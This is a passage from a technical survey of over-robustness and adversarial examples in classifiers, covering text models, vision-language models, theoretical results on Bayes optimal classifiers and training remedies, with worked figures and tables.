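The 54.7 per cent overstates the over-robust rate, because some of the new questions were faulty and some of BERT's original answers were wrong. Of 100 successful name changes checked, 84 produced a well-formed question with a different answer or none. The others produced questions that were ungrammatical, made no sense or still had the old answer. When the program swapped other kinds of words, such as verbs, only 51 per cent of the new questions were valid. BERT's original answer was exactly right for 56.4 per cent of the questions on which the search succeeded. If these two problems are unrelated, the over-robust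 rate for changed names is about 0.547 × 0.84 × 0.564, or 26 per cent.

The true rate is probably higher. The search stopped at its first success, so when that question was faulty, it may have missed a valid one. It also did not count cases where the model kept its old answer with slightly less confidence.

### Overstability, where the right answer stays the same

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, introduce the term "overstability" for a model's inability to tell a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. Their test measures the opposite of undersensitivity, although the term sounds like a synonym for it. Their program starts from a question such as which ABC division handles domestic television distribution. It changes "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", makes up an answer, and turns the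 result into a statement. After crowd workers correct the grammar, the program adds the statement to the end of the passage. The model still gets the original question, and the right answer stays the same.

Sixteen models had an average F1 score of 75.4 on the original passages and 36.4 on the altered ones. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because the program used the most damaging of up to five added sentences. With one sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2.

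A model fails this test by changing its answer when the right answer has not changed, so the altered passages are adversarial examples. The cause may still be the same weakness that Welbl and colleagues measured. A model that hardly distinguishes ABC from NBC will keep its answer when the question changes from one to the other, and it will also tend to answer from the wrong sentence when the passage mentions both. In support of this, Welbl and colleagues found that training BERT against undersensitivity also raised its F1 score on Jia and Liang's passages, from 66.0 to 70.3.

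### Familiar pictures with one thing changed

More recent tests use models that answer questions about images. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things. They added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and a third leg to birds, removed pieces from the starting position in chess, and added or removed rows on game boards. They asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

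They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05 per cent, and 75.70 per cent of their answers would have been correct for the familiar version. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12 per cent. Vo and colleagues report similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok-4. As reasoning got longer, accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40 per cent and then fell.

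Models released in 2026 still make this error. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses 554 pairs of pictures in which an image generator changed the number of some part, for example by giving a rabbit four ears. People checked every pair. The models chose their answers from four possible numbers. Of the 16 models, 14 were open-weight versions of Qwen and Gemma, and the other two were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

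Average accuracy was 91.6 per cent on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. Consistency must therefore lie between 41.1 and 49.5 per cent, depending on how often models get both pictures in a pair wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but got only 47.5 per cent of the altered ones right. Among the models reported individually, the largest Gemma 4 did best on the altered pictures, at 64.6 per cent. The majority answer of 25 people was right for 97.5 per cent of the altered pictures.

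The average is higher than in the test by Vo and colleagues, but this does not necessarily mean that models have improved, because the pictures and the form of the questions differ. Alzahrani and colleagues also switched reasoning off for the main comparison. When they switched it on for four of the open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 3.8 points on average. They did not try this with the two closed models. Warning the models that some images might be digitally altered raised the average for all 16 by 4.3 points.

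### Separating old answers from hard questions

A model may get an edited question wrong because the edit made it harder, not because of the original answer. Human accuracy is a first check on this. On IMDb, Gardner and colleagues found that human accuracy was almost the same for original reviews (94.3 per cent) and edited ones (93.9 per cent). On Quoref, a reading task about which person or thing a passage refers to, human accuracy fell from 95.2 to 88.4 per cent, so the added difficulty probably explains some of the model's loss there. The pictures used by Vo and colleagues seem to have been harder than those in CounterCount, since people working under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 per cent.

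The more direct method is to sort the model's answers to the edited questions into right answers, answers that were right before the edit, and other errors. In the table's first two rows, the last column is 100 minus the published figures.

| Test | Right | Old answer | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues, altered pictures | 17.05% | 75.70% | 7.25% |
| The same, with backgrounds removed | 38.14% | 35.12% | 26.74% |
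| Alzahrani and colleagues, altered pictures | 49.5% | 39.1% | 11.4% |

If a model guessed whenever it went wrong, its errors would be spread evenly over the wrong answers. With four options, one wrong option is the old answer and two are not. In CounterCount, those two together account for 11.4 per cent of all answers, so guessing would produce the old answer about 5.7 per cent of the time. The old answer appears a further 33.4 per cent of the time, which guessing does not explain.

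In some of the pairs where the model gave the old answer, it may already have been wrong about the ordinary picture. Accuracy on the ordinary pictures was 91.6 per cent, so this can be true of at most 8.4 per cent of pairs. Therefore, at least 30.7 per cent of the altered pictures were over-robust examples, averaged across the models.

Sorting the answers does not work when only two are possible, because every wrong answer is then the old one, even if the model guesses at random. An accuracy well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing can still be informative. When Vo and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about their altered pictures, such as whether a five-legged animal has four legs, the five models were right only 25.11 per cent of the time.

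Questions with numerical answers have a different problem. If an edit adds a fifth leg to a four-legged animal, a model that counts the legs but misses one will answer "four", which is also the old answer. To distinguish miscounting from ignoring the edit, a tester can compare how often the model answers "four" and "six", since both are wrong by one, or use edits that change the number by more than one.

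A model can also fall back on the old answer because the question is difficult. Removing the backgrounds from Vo and colleagues' pictures reduced the share of old answers by about 40 percentage points, but only about half of those answers became correct. The rest became other errors, so the models may have had trouble counting all along, although removing the background could also have made some pictures harder. However, a simple classifier that Vo and colleagues trained on the output of the models' image-processing component identified the number of legs with 95.26 per cent accuracy, so for animals, at least, the necessary information had entered the network. The share of old answers measures how often a model keeps its answer, but experiments like these are needed to find out why.

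### Which edits, and how far they go

The result also depends on which edits people choose. When two workers revised the same review for Kaushik and colleagues, both workers changed, on average, only 25.5 per cent of the words that either changed. On DROP, a reading task that involves arithmetic, a model's F1 score was 67.5 when Gardner and colleagues added a step to the reasoning and 47.3 when they changed the order of events. In CounterCount, models gave the old answer for 64 to 67 per cent of pictures with parts removed, but only 22 to 36 per cent of those with parts added. A test should report results for each kind of edit, because the overall score depends on the mix of edits.

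An edited pair also tests only one point beyond the true-label boundary. On the line used earlier, the true label changes at 0 and the prediction at 0.3. An edit from −0.2 to 0.2 reveals the error, but one from −0.2 to 0.5 does not, because the prediction has changed by then. This is a good reason to keep the edits small. A classifier that changes its prediction too early, at −0.1, would pass with either edit. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can show that a model's boundary is wrong near an input but can't confirm that it is right.

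To locate the boundaries more closely, an editor could save each version of a review while changing it from positive to negative, and other people could then label all the versions. Suppose they first label the review negative at the fourth version, but the model does so only at the seventh. The true-label boundary then lies between the third and fourth versions and the prediction boundary between the sixth and seventh, so the fourth, fifth and sixth versions are over-robust examples. Another editor might make different changes and find the boundaries in other places.

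## Whether a classifier can be accurate and avoid both errors

Adversarial training usually lowers an image classifier's accuracy on clean images. Adversarially trained classifiers are also more likely than undefended ones to keep their old answer when an alteration turns one digit into another. Some researchers have concluded that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict, but Suggala and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict to how robustness is defined. If a perturbation counts as adversarial only when it preserves the true label, a single classifier can be as accurate as possible and avoid both errors. Finding such a classifier through training has so far been harder than showing that one can exist.

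### The optimal classifier makes neither error

Suggala and colleagues prove that if the reference g is Bayes optimal, every classifier that minimises R(f) + λR_adv(f), the ordinary error plus the weighted adversarial risk, is Bayes optimal too, whatever the weight λ. The proof has three steps:

1. The adversarial risk of g relative to itself is zero. An adversarial perturbation would have to change the classifier's answer and leave g's label alone, which is impossible when the classifier is g.
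2. No classifier has a negative adversarial risk, because the attacker may always choose the zero perturbation. So g has the lowest possible value of both terms.
3. A classifier that isn't Bayes optimal has a higher ordinary error than g. Its adversarial risk can't be lower than g's, so its sum is higher and it is not a minimiser.

The proof assumes that inputs for which both classes are equally likely have probability zero. In practice, training minimises a smooth loss rather than the number of errors. The result also holds for the logistic loss, a common choice, if the probability of the more likely class always exceeds one half by at least some fixed amount, however small.

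Gosch and colleagues extend the theorem to both errors by adding a separately weighted over-robust risk to the sum, and to graphs by considering a single new node that joins a fully labelled graph. The same three steps work, because g has no over-robust examples relative to itself either. Their version also requires the set of models from which training chooses to contain a Bayes optimal classifier, which matters in practice. They leave open whether the usual graph neural networks meet this condition. The networks in their experiments probably did not, since they lacked the neighbours' labels that label propagation supplies.

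### Why accuracy has to be reported too

The ordinary error has to stay in the sum. Gosch and colleagues prove this with a two-class classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes optimal answer. Both robustness risks count only inputs on which the classifier agreed with the Bayes optimal answer before the perturbation. This classifier never agrees with it, so both risks are zero. On the block model with K = 1, the Bayes optimal classifier correctly classifies 91.7 per cent of new nodes, so this classifier would correctly classify only 8.3 per cent.

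The same loophole exists for an ordinary, imperfect classifier. Suppose f agrees with g on 98 per cent of inputs and has an adversarial risk of 30 per cent. If we reverse all its answers, it agrees with g on only 2 per cent of inputs. Both kinds of example must start from an input on which the classifier agrees with g, so neither risk can exceed 2 per cent. The adversarial risk has fallen from 30 per cent even though the classifier is now almost useless.

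Adding the ordinary error to the sum does not always prevent this. If g is always right and f has no over-robust examples, the sum is 0.02 + 0.30λ for f and at most 0.98 + 0.04λ for the reversed classifier, so the reversed classifier has the lower sum once λ exceeds about 3.7. This is consistent with the theorem, because g has a lower sum than either, but a search that can't reach g could select the reversed classifier.

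### What the conventional objective selects

In conventional training, answers are scored against the recorded label y instead of a reference. G(f) then replaces R_adv in the sum. G(f) is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but would get wrong under some perturbation within the budget. With λ = 1, the sum is R(f) + G(f), the usual robust error.

Suggala and colleagues show that this sum also leads to a Bayes optimal classifier if the distribution meets a margin condition, which requires that the share of inputs within the budget ε of a point where the Bayes optimal rule gives a different answer is zero. No allowed perturbation then changes the true label, G is zero for the optimal classifier, and the three-step proof applies again.

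Without the margin condition, some other classifier has a lower sum than the optimal classifier when λ is large enough. Suppose a share p of the inputs lies within ε of the true-label boundary. An attacker can change the optimal classifier's answer on all of these inputs, and its clean answer on them matches the recorded label at least half the time, so its G is at least p/2. A constant classifier never changes its answer, so its G is zero and its sum is at most 1. The constant classifier therefore has the lower sum whenever λ exceeds 2/p, which is 20 if p is 0.1.

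This bound is crude, and the switch can come much earlier. Suggala and colleagues generated points in two squares of side 2, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The label was 1 with probability 0.7 in the right-hand square and 0.3 in the left-hand square. The best possible error is 30 per cent, and the margin is 1 in ℓ∞ distance. Their linear classifiers, trained on 100,000 points, had an ordinary error of 30 per cent for budgets up to 1. For larger budgets, the error rose only when λ was large.

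At a budget of 1.5, which classifier does better depends on λ. The inner quarter of each square is within reach of the boundary, and the label there matches the optimal answer 70 per cent of the time, so G is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. The optimal classifier's sum is then 0.3 + 0.175λ, compared with 0.5 for a constant classifier. At λ = 1, the optimal classifier's robust error is slightly lower, at 47.5 per cent compared with 50 per cent. The constant classifier has the lower sum once λ exceeds about 1.14.

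If the classes lie closer together, the constant classifier does best at λ = 1 as well. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) studies the classifiers with the lowest possible conventional robust error, called adversarial Bayes classifiers. In one example, the inputs of two classes follow normal distributions with equal spread but different means. If the budget is smaller than half the distance between the means, there is essentially one adversarial Bayes classifier, with its boundary halfway between them. At larger budgets there is more than one.

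If two equally common classes are normally distributed with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the classifier with its boundary at 0 is Bayes optimal. Its robust error at budget ε is Φ(ε − 1), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Budget | Robust error, boundary at 0 | Robust error, constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 50% |
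| 0.9 | 46.0% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 54.0% | 50% |

With a budget of 1 or more, an attacker can move every input by 1 towards the other class, which makes the two distributions coincide. No classifier can then do better than guessing under attack, and both constant classifiers do as well as guessing. Increasing the budget from 0.9 to 1.1 therefore changes the preferred classifier from the most accurate one, with an ordinary error of 15.9 per cent, to one that ignores its input and has an ordinary error of 50 per cent. If the Bayes optimal rule is the reference, the classifier with its boundary at 0 has no adversarial or over-robust examples at any budget.

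Minimising the smooth loss may also fail to minimise the robust error. For distributions with a density, Frank proves that minimising a convex loss under attack is guaranteed to minimise the robust error if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is essentially unique. In the example with a budget of 1.1, the loss is lowest when the classifier's score is zero everywhere. A classifier whose scores are tiny but alternate in sign over short distances has almost the same loss, yet an attacker can make it wrong on every input. Uniqueness depends on the distribution as well as the budget. It holds at every budget for two normal distributions with the same mean and different spreads, but Frank cites another distribution for which it fails at every budget above zero. It is still an open question which well-behaved distributions have this uniqueness.

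When Suggala and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether benchmark datasets met the margin condition at the usual budgets. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that CIFAR-10 does not quite meet it at 8/255, since nearly 3 per cent of the attacked images seemed to show a new class. With p = 0.03, however, the general bound predicts harm only for λ above 67. The theorem's conflict is therefore real at this budget but may be small.

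### Accurate classifiers can still be fragile

Adversarial training may still be necessary in practice, despite the first theorem. If there is only one Bayes optimal rule, ordinary training on unlimited data would find it, and that rule makes neither error. But real training only approximates the optimum, and Suggala and colleagues show that a classifier can be nearly optimal in accuracy and still have an adversarial risk above 95 per cent.

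Their construction adds many irrelevant features. Suppose the optimal classifier, which uses only the relevant features, errs on 2.3 per cent of inputs, and there are also 10,000 features of pure noise, each with a standard deviation of 1. A second classifier uses the relevant features correctly but also gives every noise feature a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. The noise mostly cancels, so the error rises only to 3.7 per cent. But an attacker who changes every noise feature by 0.08 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.08 = 8. The score is typically about 4 away from zero, so this reverses the answer on more than 90 per cent of inputs. The true label stays the same because it does not depend on the noise.

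Even perfect accuracy does not guarantee robustness if the data occupy only part of the input space. Suppose the first coordinate is always 1 or −1 and determines the label, while the second is always 0. The rules sign(x₁) and sign(x₁ + 10x₂) both classify every clean input correctly, but changing the second coordinate by 0.11 can reverse the second rule's answer. For a high-dimensional version, Suggala and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a random start is very likely to end at a fragile rule, because training does not change the random initial weights on the unused coordinates.

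Both rules in this example are Bayes optimal, so the theorem allows either one as g. If g were the second rule, the perturbation of 0.11 would change the true label, and sign(x₁) would misclassify the perturbed point. Choosing between the rules requires information from outside the data, such as people's knowledge that the second coordinate should not matter.

### Larger training budgets and agreement with people

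Adversarial training corrects this sort of fragility, but on MNIST larger training budgets also reduced agreement with people on the relabelled digits. In that experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, the networks' robust accuracies, measured against the original labels, were as follows:

| Attack budget | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.2 | Trained at 0.3 | Trained at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 6% | 92% | 93% |
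| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 90% |

Raising the training budget from 0.3 to 0.4 increased robust accuracy by one point at 0.3 and by 83 points at 0.4. A person with an image editor could change the digit in 88 per cent of images at 0.4, so most of the 83-point gain must come from images that can be altered within the budget to show a readable digit that the network now misclassifies.

A budget that is too large for the margin condition would explain this result, but it would not explain why Tramèr and colleagues report that even networks robust only to changes below 0.1 were more over-robust than an undefended network. Perturbations that small rarely change which digit an image shows, so almost all the training labels were correct. The networks must have learned something from those labels that made them ignore larger changes.

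### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a simple artificial task. A hidden value z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees d + 2 features:

- x₁ = z/2
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise
- x₃ to x_{d+2} are independent normal variables with mean z/√d and variance k

The true label is the sign of x₁. Since x₁ is always 0.5 or −0.5, no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.5 can change the label. In the world at large, k is large. If k is 100, for example, x₂ matches z only 50.5 per cent of the time, so it is almost useless for predicting z.

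The collected dataset has fewer odd cases than the real world because its makers removed some, much as MNIST's makers centred and straightened the digits. This reduces k to 1 + α for some small α. If α is 0.1, x₂ matches z about 95.5 per cent of the time, which makes it a good predictor. It is also twice as large as x₁, so reversing its sign takes a perturbation of 1. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust. The number of bright pixels in an MNIST digit is one example.

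Compare a classifier that uses only x₁ with one that uses only x₂. Leaving aside a small amount of label noise that the model also includes, their conventional robust accuracies are:

| Budget | sign(x₁) | sign(x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95.5% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 95.5% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 95.5% |

When perturbations can be as large as 0.6, the test ranks the wrong classifier higher. Given an input with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, an attacker can lower x₁ to −0.1, which changes the true label. The classifier that uses x₁ fails the test because it correctly changes its answer, while the one that uses x₂ passes because it keeps its answer, even though it is over-robust at this input.

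The model also suggests how smaller budgets could do harm. After the worst perturbation of size ε, x₁ still has size 0.5 − ε, and x₂ has size 1 − ε when it matches z. In that case, x₂ is twice as large as x₁ without an attack, 2.25 times as large at ε = 0.1, and six times as large at ε = 0.4. Training a network that combines the two features would thus increasingly favor reliance on x₂ well before the budget reaches 0.5. This is only an illustration, but it fits the results for networks trained at small budgets.

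The remaining features explain the opposite error. Each one alone is nearly useless for predicting the label, but their sum divided by √d has a mean of z and predicts the label about 83 per cent of the time when α is 0.1. An attacker who changes each feature by 2/√d shifts this scaled sum by 2. With 10,000 such features, a change of 0.02 in each is enough to reverse a typical answer, so a classifier that relies on them will have adversarial examples.

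Tramèr and colleagues go further and claim that the Bayes optimal classifier on the tidied data has this weakness, but that does not seem to follow from their formulas. Since x₁ reveals z exactly and the label noise is independent of the other features, the rule sign(x₁) is Bayes optimal, and it withstands every perturbation below 0.5. The proof assumes that the optimal classifier also gives weight to the weak features. A trained network might well do so if x₁ were hard to learn, a possibility they mention in a footnote. On that reading, their model is consistent with the theorem of Suggala and colleagues. The task has a classifier that makes neither error, but imperfect learning can produce one that relies on the weak features, and a large training budget can produce one that relies on x₂.

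### Remedies and what they were tested on

A fix for over-robustness is of little use if it makes the classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples again, so tests need to cover both errors. Most of the methods below were tested on both.

| Method | How it is meant to work | Tested on adversarial examples | Tested on over-robust examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation with shifts and rotations | Makes unwanted features less useful | Yes | Yes |
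| Independence cross-entropy | Moves all class information into the scores | No | Yes, without a distance limit |
| Training on both kinds of altered image | Supplies correct labels on both sides of the boundary | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced adversarial training, for text | Separates edits that change the label from edits that do not | Yes | Yes |
| Oracle-aligned adversarial training | Avoids enforcing the old label at large budgets | Yes | Not in its main results |

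In the artificial task, **data augmentation** can leave x₁ as the only useful feature if the designer knows that x₂ and the weak features should not matter and randomises them in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues tried a version of this on MNIST. For every training image, they drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift, attacked each transformed image within the budget, and trained on the most damaging result.

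High robust accuracy against this combined attack became harder to achieve as the budget grew. At large budgets this is partly a good sign, because the test also penalises networks for correctly changing their answer. On relabelled digits at 0.4, networks trained with augmentation agreed with people more often than those trained without it. But even with augmentation, networks trained at large budgets did worse than an undefended network. One reason may be that shifting or rotating a digit barely changes its number of bright pixels, so this augmentation leaves at least one overly robust feature intact.

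Jacobsen and colleagues designed the **independence cross-entropy** for their invertible network, whose outputs are class scores z_s and remaining outputs z_n. Ordinary training rewards the network for putting enough information in z_s to identify the class, but not for putting all the class information there. In their experiment with two spheres, a second classifier trained only on z_n could tell the spheres apart in places where the original classifier could not, so the network contained class information that the original classifier did not use.

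They write the total information about the label y as I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The new loss tries to remove class information from z_n. For one image, it is

−log p_s + log p_n,

where p_s is the probability that the scores give to the correct class and p_n is the probability that the second classifier gives to it. The second classifier learns to raise p_n, while the main network learns to raise p_s and lower p_n. If p_s is 0.9 and p_n falls from 0.8 to 0.1, which is chance level for ten digits, the loss falls from about −0.12 to −2.20.

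Jacobsen and colleagues prove that, if z_n contains no information about the label, the scores keep all the information about the label even after an adversary has changed the distribution of inputs. The proof assumes that the adversary's changes don't make z_n informative again, and that z_n doesn't make the scores more informative when the two are combined. Nothing forces an attacker to respect these assumptions. High mutual information also doesn't guarantee correct answers, since the output of a binary classifier that is always wrong reveals as much about the label as the output of one that is always right. Jacobsen and colleagues report that the loss works well in practice, but they did not report its robustness to ordinary adversarial perturbations, as Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*.

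Rauter and colleagues themselves tested **training on both kinds of example**. They used Tramèr and colleagues' program to alter MNIST digits and asked ten people to label 500 of the altered images. They then trained a small network on these images, on ordinary adversarial examples with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, or on both. They measured the network's agreement with people on 100 digits altered by hand.

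| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then human-labelled digits | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then human-labelled digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary, then both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on the two kinds one after the other worked badly. It raised the adversarially trained network's agreement with people by 9 points but lowered its accuracy under attack by 37. Training on both at once was a much better compromise. Compared with adversarial training alone, it raised agreement by 13 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 10. The trade-off remained, since ordinary training still gave the highest agreement.

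The best network depends on how often each kind of example occurs. Rauter and colleagues averaged the two scores with different weights and found that the network trained on both kinds scored highest when over-robust examples made up 43 to 90 per cent of the attacks. Adversarial training alone was better below that range, and ordinary training was better above it.

The scores also fluctuated during training. After 923 rounds, the network had 87 per cent accuracy under attack and 76 per cent agreement with people, which would be close to the best scores on both measures. But choosing that round afterwards probably makes the method look better than it is, and with 100 test images the margin of error is about nine points either way. Some of the reported scores, such as 57.9 per cent, aren't possible on 100 images, so the published description of the test must be incomplete.

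When Rauter and colleagues used labels assigned by the program instead of by people, further training reduced the ordinary network's clean accuracy from 99.9 to 7.9 per cent and its agreement with people to 25.9 per cent. Choosing a reference therefore requires as much care when training on altered images as when testing on them.

Text models show a similar conflict. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call a model fickle if it changes its answer when it shouldn't and obstinate if it keeps its answer when it shouldn't. They tested models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences mean the same. Standard adversarial training against fickleness could make the models more obstinate. Their method adds contrastive learning, which moves the internal representation of an input closer to those of edits that preserve the label and further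 from those of edits that change it. They report improvements on both errors.

In text, reducing one error doesn't always increase the other. Welbl and colleagues found that training BERT to distinguish one name from another can reduce both. On the relabelled digits, by contrast, adversarial training had made the networks insensitive to differences that people use to tell digits apart.

**Oracle-aligned adversarial training** is meant for budgets at which some perturbations change the true label and others do not. Addepalli and colleagues (2022) propose it in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They try to match the network's predictions to what a person would see, instead of always enforcing the original label. They report better accuracy under attack than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, at both 16/255 and 8/255, which is evidence about adversarial examples only.

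The most direct remedy would be to train the classifier to minimise the sum from the theorem, using a reference to check every perturbation. Suggala and colleagues compare this with conventional training by deriving an upper limit on the sum that each method minimises. The conventional limit depends on how steeply the classifier's score changes, so lowering it favours flat scores, and a constant classifier has the flattest. The limit for the reference-based sum is low even for a steep classifier, provided that its scores stay close to g, so it allows the classifier's answer to change sharply where the true label changes.

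They suggest using a large network already trained on related data as the reference, although the classifier would then tend to copy that network's mistakes. They leave this for future work.
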